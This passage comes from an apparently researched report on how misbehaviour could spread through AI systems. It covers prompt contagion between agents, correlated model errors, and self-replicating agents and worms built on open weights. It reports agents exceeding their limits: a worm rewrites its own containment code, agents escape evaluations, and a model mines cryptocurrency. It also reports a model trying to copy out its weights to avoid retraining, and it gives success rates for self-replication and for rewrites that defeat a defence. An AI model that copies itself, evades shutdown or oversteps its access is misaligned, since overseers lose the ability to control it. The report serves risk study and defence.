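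Repeated contact is also harder to model, because the outcomes of different meetings may not be independent. If they were, a 5% chance of success per meeting would give a 40% chance over ten meetings with the same agent. But an agent that refuses a message once because of how its model was trained may refuse it all ten times, and so may thousands of other copies with similar instructions. An average $p$ of 0.30 might then mean that 30% of messages work on nearly every copy and the rest on none, in which case most outbreaks would end at once and a few would be enormous. Contact can also cure an agent, as when warned agents persuaded affected ones to delete a virus.

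People who spread malicious prompts among agents can study a defence and rewrite the prompts to get around it, whereas a biological virus can only evolve. Lee and Tiwari marked messages from other agents with a special symbol, which at first blocked every attack. After they rewrote the prompt to get around the symbol, 76% of attacks succeeded. Defenders can act just as suddenly, by changing the instructions of every agent they run. An estimate of the reproduction number for agents might therefore be out of date within days. Memon and colleagues say that even for diseases, reproduction numbers summarise how a system is behaving and aren't fixed constants.

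### What nobody has measured

To calculate $R_0$ for agents in real use, someone would need to know:

- how many other agents a typical agent exchanges messages or files with, and how unevenly those contacts are spread
- how often an ordinary contact passes a behaviour on, for each pair of sending and receiving models
- how long an agent stays affected, and whether it can become affected again
- what share of agents run each model, including fine-tuned versions
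- how quickly a message changes as agents pass it on.

To predict the total number of affected agents, modellers would also need to know how often misaligned behaviour arises without contact between agents. No published study seems to have measured any of these quantities across deployed agents.

Wu and colleagues come closest to separating the last quantity from contagion. In their tests, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% after the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already in progress. The researchers had a modified Qwen model write these records. They say their results don't show how often such behaviour starts naturally, or that it would spread by itself.

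They also found that contacts may be hard to count. They tested mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents in separate containers meant to isolate each agent's work. With the default settings, one container could read a file served from another if it had the address. A developer who counted only intended messages would miss contacts made this way.

Without these measurements, the models can't show whether any real network is above or below the threshold. The failed attempts on Moltbook are consistent with an $R_0$ below one for those messages on that network, but a better message or a different network could raise it above one.

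In these models, the kind of prevention that helps most depends on whether $R_0$ is above or below one. If $R_0$ is 0.79, each initial case of misbehaviour leads to about five affected agents in total, so halving the number of initial cases halves the harm. If $R_0$ is well above one, halving the initial cases mostly just delays the outbreak. The delay is about a round and a half in the equation from Gu and colleagues, assuming that every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers. Reducing contacts or making agents more resistant would help far more in that case.

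Mathematical models also show which measurements would be most useful. In the two-model example, an outbreak could grow if the resistant model's transmission probability was 0.08, but not if it was 0.02. A laboratory could usually detect that difference with about 200 test meetings for each version of a model, which is feasible. Counting the contacts of agents on private machines would be much harder, because the operators would have to agree to share the data.

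## Simultaneous failures in systems built on the same model

Systems that run on the same model can make the same mistake at the same time even if they never exchange a message, so limiting contact between agents doesn't prevent these failures. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a hypothetical company that uses one coding agent on its laptops, test servers and cloud accounts. A popular add-on gives every copy of the agent a dormant rule to delete files and backups, and months later the wording of a routine email activates it. Copies with access to the backups destroy them, though any that can only draft text delete nothing. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to 5 August 2026. A flaw that nobody planted could also make many systems fail together.

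### One flaw in a hundred systems

Suppose 100 systems each fail on 1% of inputs, so that an average of one system fails per input. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on a given input is about one in 13 million. If all their failures come from one shared flaw, the chance that all 100 fail on that input is 1%.

Most real groups of systems probably fall in between. The table shows what happens as a common flaw accounts for more of each system's failures.

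| Failures due to the common flaw | Average failures per input | Inputs on which at least one system fails | Inputs on which all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | Practically none |
| A tenth | 1 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 1 | 40% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

A company that tests only its own system would measure a 1% failure rate in every row, so it couldn't tell which row applied. The difference may not matter if each failure causes a small, separate harm, such as a wrong price in one shop, but it matters a great deal if the systems are supposed to back each other up, or if people can cope with one failure at a time but not a hundred at once.

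### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that each decision-maker can gain by adopting the shared model even though the group loses.

In a simplified example, ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and a shared model would cut this to 8%, so each employer has a reason to adopt it. But if the employers make their mistakes independently without the model, a good applicant who applies to all ten is almost certain to get an offer, whereas with the model all ten reject the same 8% of good applicants. The employers are worse off as a group only if their own mistakes were fairly independent and the model isn't accurate enough to make up for the lost variety.

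Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked at the same problem from the applicants' side. They studied systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person, and the hypothesis that models with shared components produce more similar outcomes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas with real CVs and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% still got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

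In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person. Among the methods that used language models, employers hired the fewest top applicants when they all shared one model. They did best with the latest models from five companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than the errors of randomly chosen models, so accuracy mattered more than variety in this case. Applicants who found a job were happier with it when employers shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

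### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong. Ignoring correct answers prevents two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

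| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

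Two models can share an architecture (the design of the network) without sharing any weights, so the effect of building on the same weights may be larger than 7.6 points.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who bought one to check the other would have found almost none of these shared errors by comparing their answers.

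Closed models from different companies also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

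$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

For the three models, this comes to about 1.2, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The models are old, but the result shows that errors can be highly correlated in a market with no open weights.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests small models on rough numerical estimates. In one set of results, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models. But errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between unrelated models. This suggests that, at least for this kind of task, systems built on exactly the same model may share errors much more than systems built on related models.

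### Hard questions and common flaws

Two models can fail together simply because a question is hard. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each fails a random 40% of the hard half. Each model then fails 20% of the whole test. Both fail on 8% of the questions, twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent, even though they share no particular flaw.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This seriously challenges the earlier results. Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study, and Raghavan helped develop the theory of monoculture.

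However, adjusting for question difficulty can hide a flaw that models really do share. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them disappeared, because the calculation treated any question they all missed as a hard one. It reappeared as they added other developers' models that got some of those questions right. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which consists mostly of open-weight models, two clusters remained even with a more flexible statistical model. The clusters seemed to reflect the models' developers and families, and differences between subjects such as mathematics and reading didn't explain them.

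Multiple-choice tests can mislead in other ways. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern shared across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. After allowing for wrong answers that every model is prone to choose, they still found more agreement on wrong answers than chance would produce. They then tried to predict which pairs of models would agree most by compressing the models' replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts, using software similar to that used for zip files. Two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common.

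After an adjustment for the characters each model tends to use, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for agreement on wrong answers, and the least similar scored 0.086. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The method needs only a model's outputs, so a customer could use it to choose a backup for a closed model. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether backups chosen this way work better.

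The way to prevent a joint failure depends on its cause. Switching half the systems to another model could protect that half if the failure comes from a flaw in the original base model, but would do little if the question is hard for every model.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote on each result. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote programs for the same missile-defence problem, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

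*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, testing 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Different agents made this mistake, in different programming languages.

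Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

Mixing models makes voting more effective. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Groups of five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups of five from a single model. Changing the instructions given to the models made hardly any difference.

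Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it is still unclear whether models are becoming more alike as they improve.

Shared errors may be most dangerous where people treat agreement as confirmation. *ClinEdge* (2026) reports that seven systems for reading medical images all failed on 11 of 32 real cases. On nine of the test's 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. No system reported uncertainty about a case it got wrong. The researchers chose unusual cases, so these failure rates don't apply to routine scans.

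Developers also use language models to check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tended to overrate less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. Adding more judges may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that shared errors can make agreement among judges look like stronger evidence than it is. A monitoring model could similarly miss misaligned behaviour if it has the same blind spot as the agent it monitors. But these studies measured wrong answers and faulty code, and misaligned behaviour may not follow the same pattern.

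### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who finds an input that makes one model misbehave can sometimes reuse it on others. Public weights help the attacker find such an input and test it in private.

An attack developed on one model will work on a second if the second responds to the input in a similar way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which such attacks succeeded on other models to the extent that the models shared structure. The researchers could predict this success by comparing the models' gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. Shared structure would help explain why attacks developed on a base model work relatively well on models derived from it.

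Attacks developed on open models work less reliably on unrelated closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that some of their attacks also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but rarely on Claude 2. Developers have since replaced all of these models. More recently, Anthropic reported that the attacks that got past GLM-5.3's refusals failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Attacks can also transfer from closed models to open ones. For example, the mind-virus prompts tuned on Gemini 3 Flash worked on DeepSeek and Qwen.

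A developer that sells a closed model and publishes an open one might give attackers a better stand-in for the closed model than another developer's open model would, since models from the same developer tend to share more errors on multiple-choice questions. But these shared errors don't prove that attacks will transfer.

### Whether openness adds variety

Tse and colleagues warn about flaws in a few widely used base models, but they also say that open weights reduce dependence on any single point of failure and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. The signatories of the July 2026 letter made a similar argument.

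A simple measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen systems run on the same model, which equals the sum of the squares of the models' market shares. Suppose three closed models start with 50%, 30% and 20% of all use, and open models then take users from each in proportion to its share.

| Market | Chance that two systems share a model |
|---|---|
| Three closed models only | 38% |
| One open model takes 30% of use, and ten others take 1% each | 23% |
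| One open model takes 70% of use | 52% |

In this example, a single new open model adds variety as long as its share stays below about 55%. Openness can therefore make the whole market more varied even if one model dominates the open part.

This measure overstates the benefit of adding another model because it treats different models as completely independent, which they aren't. It also ignores differences between versions of the same model. Users of an open model may run many different versions and fine-tunes, so a bad update is less likely to affect them all at once, but a flaw in the original weights can still affect most of them.

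To settle the question, researchers would need to know how much work each base model and its derived models do, for both open and closed models. They would also need separate figures for important uses such as hospitals or power grids, and an estimate of what users of open models would otherwise have chosen.

Qwen's 69% share of new derived language models is based on the number of models rather than how much they are used, and it leaves out closed models. Qwen and the models derived from it could therefore still do only a small part of the world's AI work. Companies such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many developers' models, can measure the use of both open and closed models, but their customers may not be typical and they can't see models running on private machines.

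Open weights probably increase the variety of models in use overall, because a single open model would need a very large share of all use to reduce it. One model could still reach that share within a single country or industry, especially where cost or privacy rules out closed services and most organisations choose the same free model.

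## Agents that copy themselves using open weights

A model normally spreads to new machines because people install it. An agent that could copy its own weights and software to other machines would spread without anyone installing it, and its copies would keep running after its operator switched off the original. Researchers call this self-replication. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. No model could complete every step at the time. In May and June 2026, two groups of researchers reported that open-weight models could do so against easy targets.

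### Ability, tendency and who starts the copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to self-replicate from its tendency to try. The experiments, done at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, measured only ability.

Deliberately launching a self-copying agent is misuse, and the agent needs only the ability to copy itself, because a person tells it what to do. If an agent starts copying itself when nobody asked it to, that is misaligned behaviour, which requires the tendency as well as the ability. Evidence about ability therefore bears directly on the risk of misuse, but assessing the risk of misaligned copying also requires evidence about tendency.

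Early tests of self-replication examined each step separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested whether models could obtain resources, get weights out of a developer's systems, set up a copy on new computers and keep it running. In 2025 they concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the steps. AISI's measured success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

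Over the same period, developers gave replication a smaller role in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities that require stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues describe the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI as of May 2026. Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then in 2024 made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Neither framework applies to Alibaba, whose Qwen models did the copying in Palisade's tests.

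### Why open weights matter on this route

If an agent runs on a closed model, the provider can stop all its copies by closing the account. A copy that carries an open-weight model has no account to close, so stopping the spread means finding and cleaning every affected machine.

A closed model can also start this kind of spread by installing an open model on the new machine. Claude and GPT models did this in Palisade's tests because they had no access to their own weights. The closed model's provider could have switched off the first agent, but not the copies of the open model it had installed.

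Whether a misaligned goal survives copying depends on where it is stored. Palisade's agents copied their instructions along with the weights, so a harmful goal in the instructions would reach the new machine even if a closed model had installed an open one. A goal that Claude had learned in training would not carry over unless Claude wrote it into the instructions, because the copy would be a Qwen model. An open model could also lose a harmful goal it had learned in fine-tuning if it installed the public weights instead of its own. In a minority of successful runs, the agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

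Since the Qwen models in these tests are already public, a new release adds to the danger mainly if the model is better at copying itself or runs on cheaper machines.

### The Palisade tests

In each run, the researchers told an agent to break into one other machine and install a working model there, along with the agent's software and instructions. They had built a single weakness into the target. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives the results for five models. The success rates exclude runs where the model refused the task.

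| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for the open models, because anyone who wanted to launch such an agent could remove the refusals. It makes less sense for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time and succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B had 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 47%, and its tie with GPT-5.4 may be a coincidence.

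Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a Qwen model rather than its own weights. That Qwen model would then have to make the next copy, and its success rate is lower.

Newer models succeeded much more often than older ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.5, released six months later, succeeded in 16%. Among the open models, Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 of its runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13%. Qwen3.5-122B sometimes gained full control of the target, but most of those attempts failed while it was setting up the copy. The researchers had not tuned the software around the model for this task, so better software might prevent some of those failures.

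### Several copies in a row

For the spread to continue, each copy has to make another. To test this, the researchers started new runs of Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier agents had set up. The second step succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%, again excluding refusals. With one try at each step, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 0.1%.

An agent that fails can try again, however. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

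$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Tries allowed at each step | First step | Second step | Third step | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 61% | 46% | 25% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 94% | 84% | 79% |

An agent that never gave up would need about 33 tries on average to complete all three steps. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed tries took as long, completing the steps would take about 17 to 33 hours. By the threshold rule for the reproduction number, the number of copies would keep growing only if each copy, with a 9% success rate, could make more than 11 tries before someone shut it down.

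As with repeated meetings between agents, real attempts may not be independent, so retrying may help less than it does in the table. The targets had different weaknesses, so the lower rates at later steps don't necessarily mean that copies get worse.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the agent on the first machine one instruction and left it alone. It copied itself to the second machine and started the copy, which did the same on the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

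This run shows that an open-weight model can complete a chain without help, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed. If the model's 33% success rate held at every step, a three-step chain would succeed about 4% of the time with one attempt per step.

### The Toronto worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The 2017 worm WannaCry disabled hundreds of thousands of systems within days, but it always attacked in the same way, so installing the right patch stopped it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different approach for each machine, so one patch would not stop it.

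The researchers don't name the model, which dates from 2025 and fits on one data-centre graphics processor. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found the planted weakness on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

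Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded. The worm still reached most of the network because different copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had failed to control, much as in the retry calculation.

The 20.4 copies contained the worm's software but not its model. The researchers had too few graphics processors to run a model inside every simulated network, so all the copies in the main experiment used a shared pool. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm installed its model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts. In the full design, machines with a suitable processor run the model and answer requests from copies on weaker devices. A defender could cut off those copies by cleaning the machines they depend on, but cleaning any single machine would not stop the whole worm.

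The worm took about five days to reach half the network because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. Defenders of a real network would have had longer to react than they had with WannaCry, though faster models would shorten that time.

The researchers had also built limits into the worm to contain it. *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in one case the worm rewrote a limit in its own code without being told to. The main barriers held because they were outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not reach them. But a criminal or a spy agency that released a worm like this with instructions to stay inside one company could not rely on it to obey. Releasing it would be misuse, and any spread beyond that company would also be misaligned behaviour.

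### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Both experiments needed expensive processors. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two that together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and Qwen3.6-27B ran on one that cost $1 to $2 an hour. Few servers on the public internet have such hardware, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with it would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

Anthropic researchers have studied whether agents could copy themselves onto much cheaper devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a 9-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating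 AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 300-word reply takes about 17 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to make one copy. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a network to take days to double in size.

When Zhou and Freeman tested the full process, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the process. They roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at the same rate.

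Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. His objection is strong for the eight-device test. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and switching off that server would presumably have ended the spread. The researchers had also left the devices unprotected, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a network of copies could survive without a central shut-off point, which is the danger the researchers warn about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warnings about open models, as it did with its report on GLM-5.3.

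Many insecure devices do exist, however. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* notes that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines reported in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

### How far the results apply to real networks

Security specialists mostly accepted the Palisade and Toronto results but doubted that the same agents would get far in a well-run company. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, as saying that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026) reports that Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, found the study interesting but saw no reason to panic, since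 the researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves.

Both groups of researchers acknowledge that their targets were poorly defended. Palisade's targets had none of the defences that companies normally use, and the researchers told each agent which machine to attack. In the Toronto network, every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, the worm would have had about three targets instead of 33.

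O'Reilly also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. This objection is strong for Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, but weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which had the higher success rate and would take up about 26 gigabytes at the same precision. Air and colleagues add that large model transfers are routine in places with suitable processors, so a copy might attract less attention there than in an ordinary office.

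Two security officers quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* disagree somewhat about how soon criminals will use autonomous AI worms. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security presumes that attackers are already working on similar tools. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet thinks that in the near term attackers are more likely to use AI for separate parts of an attack, because real networks are messier than laboratory ones. Both advise against panic, and their advice is more credible because they work for companies that sell security products and could profit from alarm.

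### Signs that agents try

The agents in all of these experiments copied themselves because researchers told them to. There is less evidence that agents would do so on their own, and the results depend heavily on the situation.

Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. In another study, researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. However, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models became much more capable.

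These findings are compatible because a model might almost never try to copy itself in ordinary use but do so often in a few unusual situations. Even if testers saw no attempts in 1,000 ordinary runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. If people ran the model millions of times a day, that rate would mean thousands of attempts daily.

### Cases outside the laboratory

O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that carried its own language model from machine to machine. The published experiments don't include such a case either.

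The closest real cases involve agents that got out of a test. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models affected outside parties during cybersecurity evaluations that had internet access by mistake. It found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the scan had missed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also reached real systems. But to self-replicate by leaving a working copy behind, these closed models would also have had to steal their own weights or install an open model.

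According to Qubit, an Alibaba model called Rome got out of its own system in March 2026 and used outside servers to mine cryptocurrency. If that account is accurate, the agent took computing power that nobody had given it, which is one thing a self-copying agent would need to do.

If an agent on a private machine copied itself to someone else's server, the first sign would probably be unexplained traffic or a busy processor. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 security report that Air and colleagues cite. That is long enough for hundreds of tries at Palisade's pace.

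## Measures that limit spread before and after release

A company that takes ten days to notice an intruder has little chance of stopping an agent that can copy itself in an hour, so it helps to act earlier. Developers can act until they publish the weights. After that, only the safeguards that survive in the weights and the precautions that hosting sites and operators choose to take can limit harm. People who want to cause harm will skip the precautions, so researchers have concentrated on safeguards in the weights. Misaligned behaviour is in one way easier to guard against than deliberate misuse, because operators don't want it and so have a reason to keep their controls on.

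### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that less of it is available if someone strips the model's refusals. If the data did not cover how to make a virus more dangerous, for example, stripping the refusals achieves little until somebody supplies that information. Modified copies and derived models start with the same gap because they are built from the original weights.

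In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out biology that could help someone build a weapon. A program first flagged every document containing at least two keywords from a list, and a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

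Researchers tested models trained on filtered data on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model, and they did about as well as it did on other subjects.

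The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific text about the missing topics. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. Filtering should therefore survive the ordinary fine-tuning that often weakens refusals.

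The resistance looks weaker in terms of money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the amount used to train the models.

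One experiment used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Viral proteins were removed from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Moving from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability for at most about $80. An attacker can get such sequences from public databases, but text about turning a virus into a weapon may be harder to collect. For language models, this could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

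Other researchers have used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Restoring the knowledge after filtering took about ten times as much fine-tuning as restoring it after unlearning, in which developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by interspersing ordinary training with steps that suppressed the model's medical knowledge.

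| Study | Largest model | Missing knowledge | Effort needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | About 10 times as much as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine, with active suppression | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

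If the same factor of 20 applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the cost of restoring the knowledge would rise from under $100 to under $2,000. This might deter an amateur but not a group with funding. All of these models are far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, and it is unclear how the results scale. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training, which contradicts an earlier finding by Rathi and Radford.

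Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. That is a fair point about experts, but a novice might need the model to explain the paper.

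### Why hacking and goals are harder to filter

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of facts from a recognisable set of papers. A model that hasn't learned them can't easily work them out, because checking a guess requires a laboratory. Hacking depends more on general programming skill. Defenders and attackers use the same descriptions of software flaws, and an agent can try an attack on a copy of a program and see within seconds whether it worked. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would probably make the model bad at programming.

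Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. The research they review suggests that filtering lasts best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering and works less well for niche topics. The details of the filtering also matter, since one attempt for gpt-oss was ineffective.

Filtering training data can't ensure that a model has good goals. An agent needs no specialist knowledge to delete a team's files or cheat in a test. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole subject can produce a lasting safeguard, but removing examples of a bad tendency, such as toxic language, doesn't. Filtering would still limit the damage a misaligned agent could do, because the agent would lack the knowledge that was removed.

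Tamper resistance is meant to make a model's training hard to undo, so it would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. If a developer released a tamper-resistant model with a hidden flaw, users might find the flaw harder to remove.

### Tamper resistance and tests on modified copies

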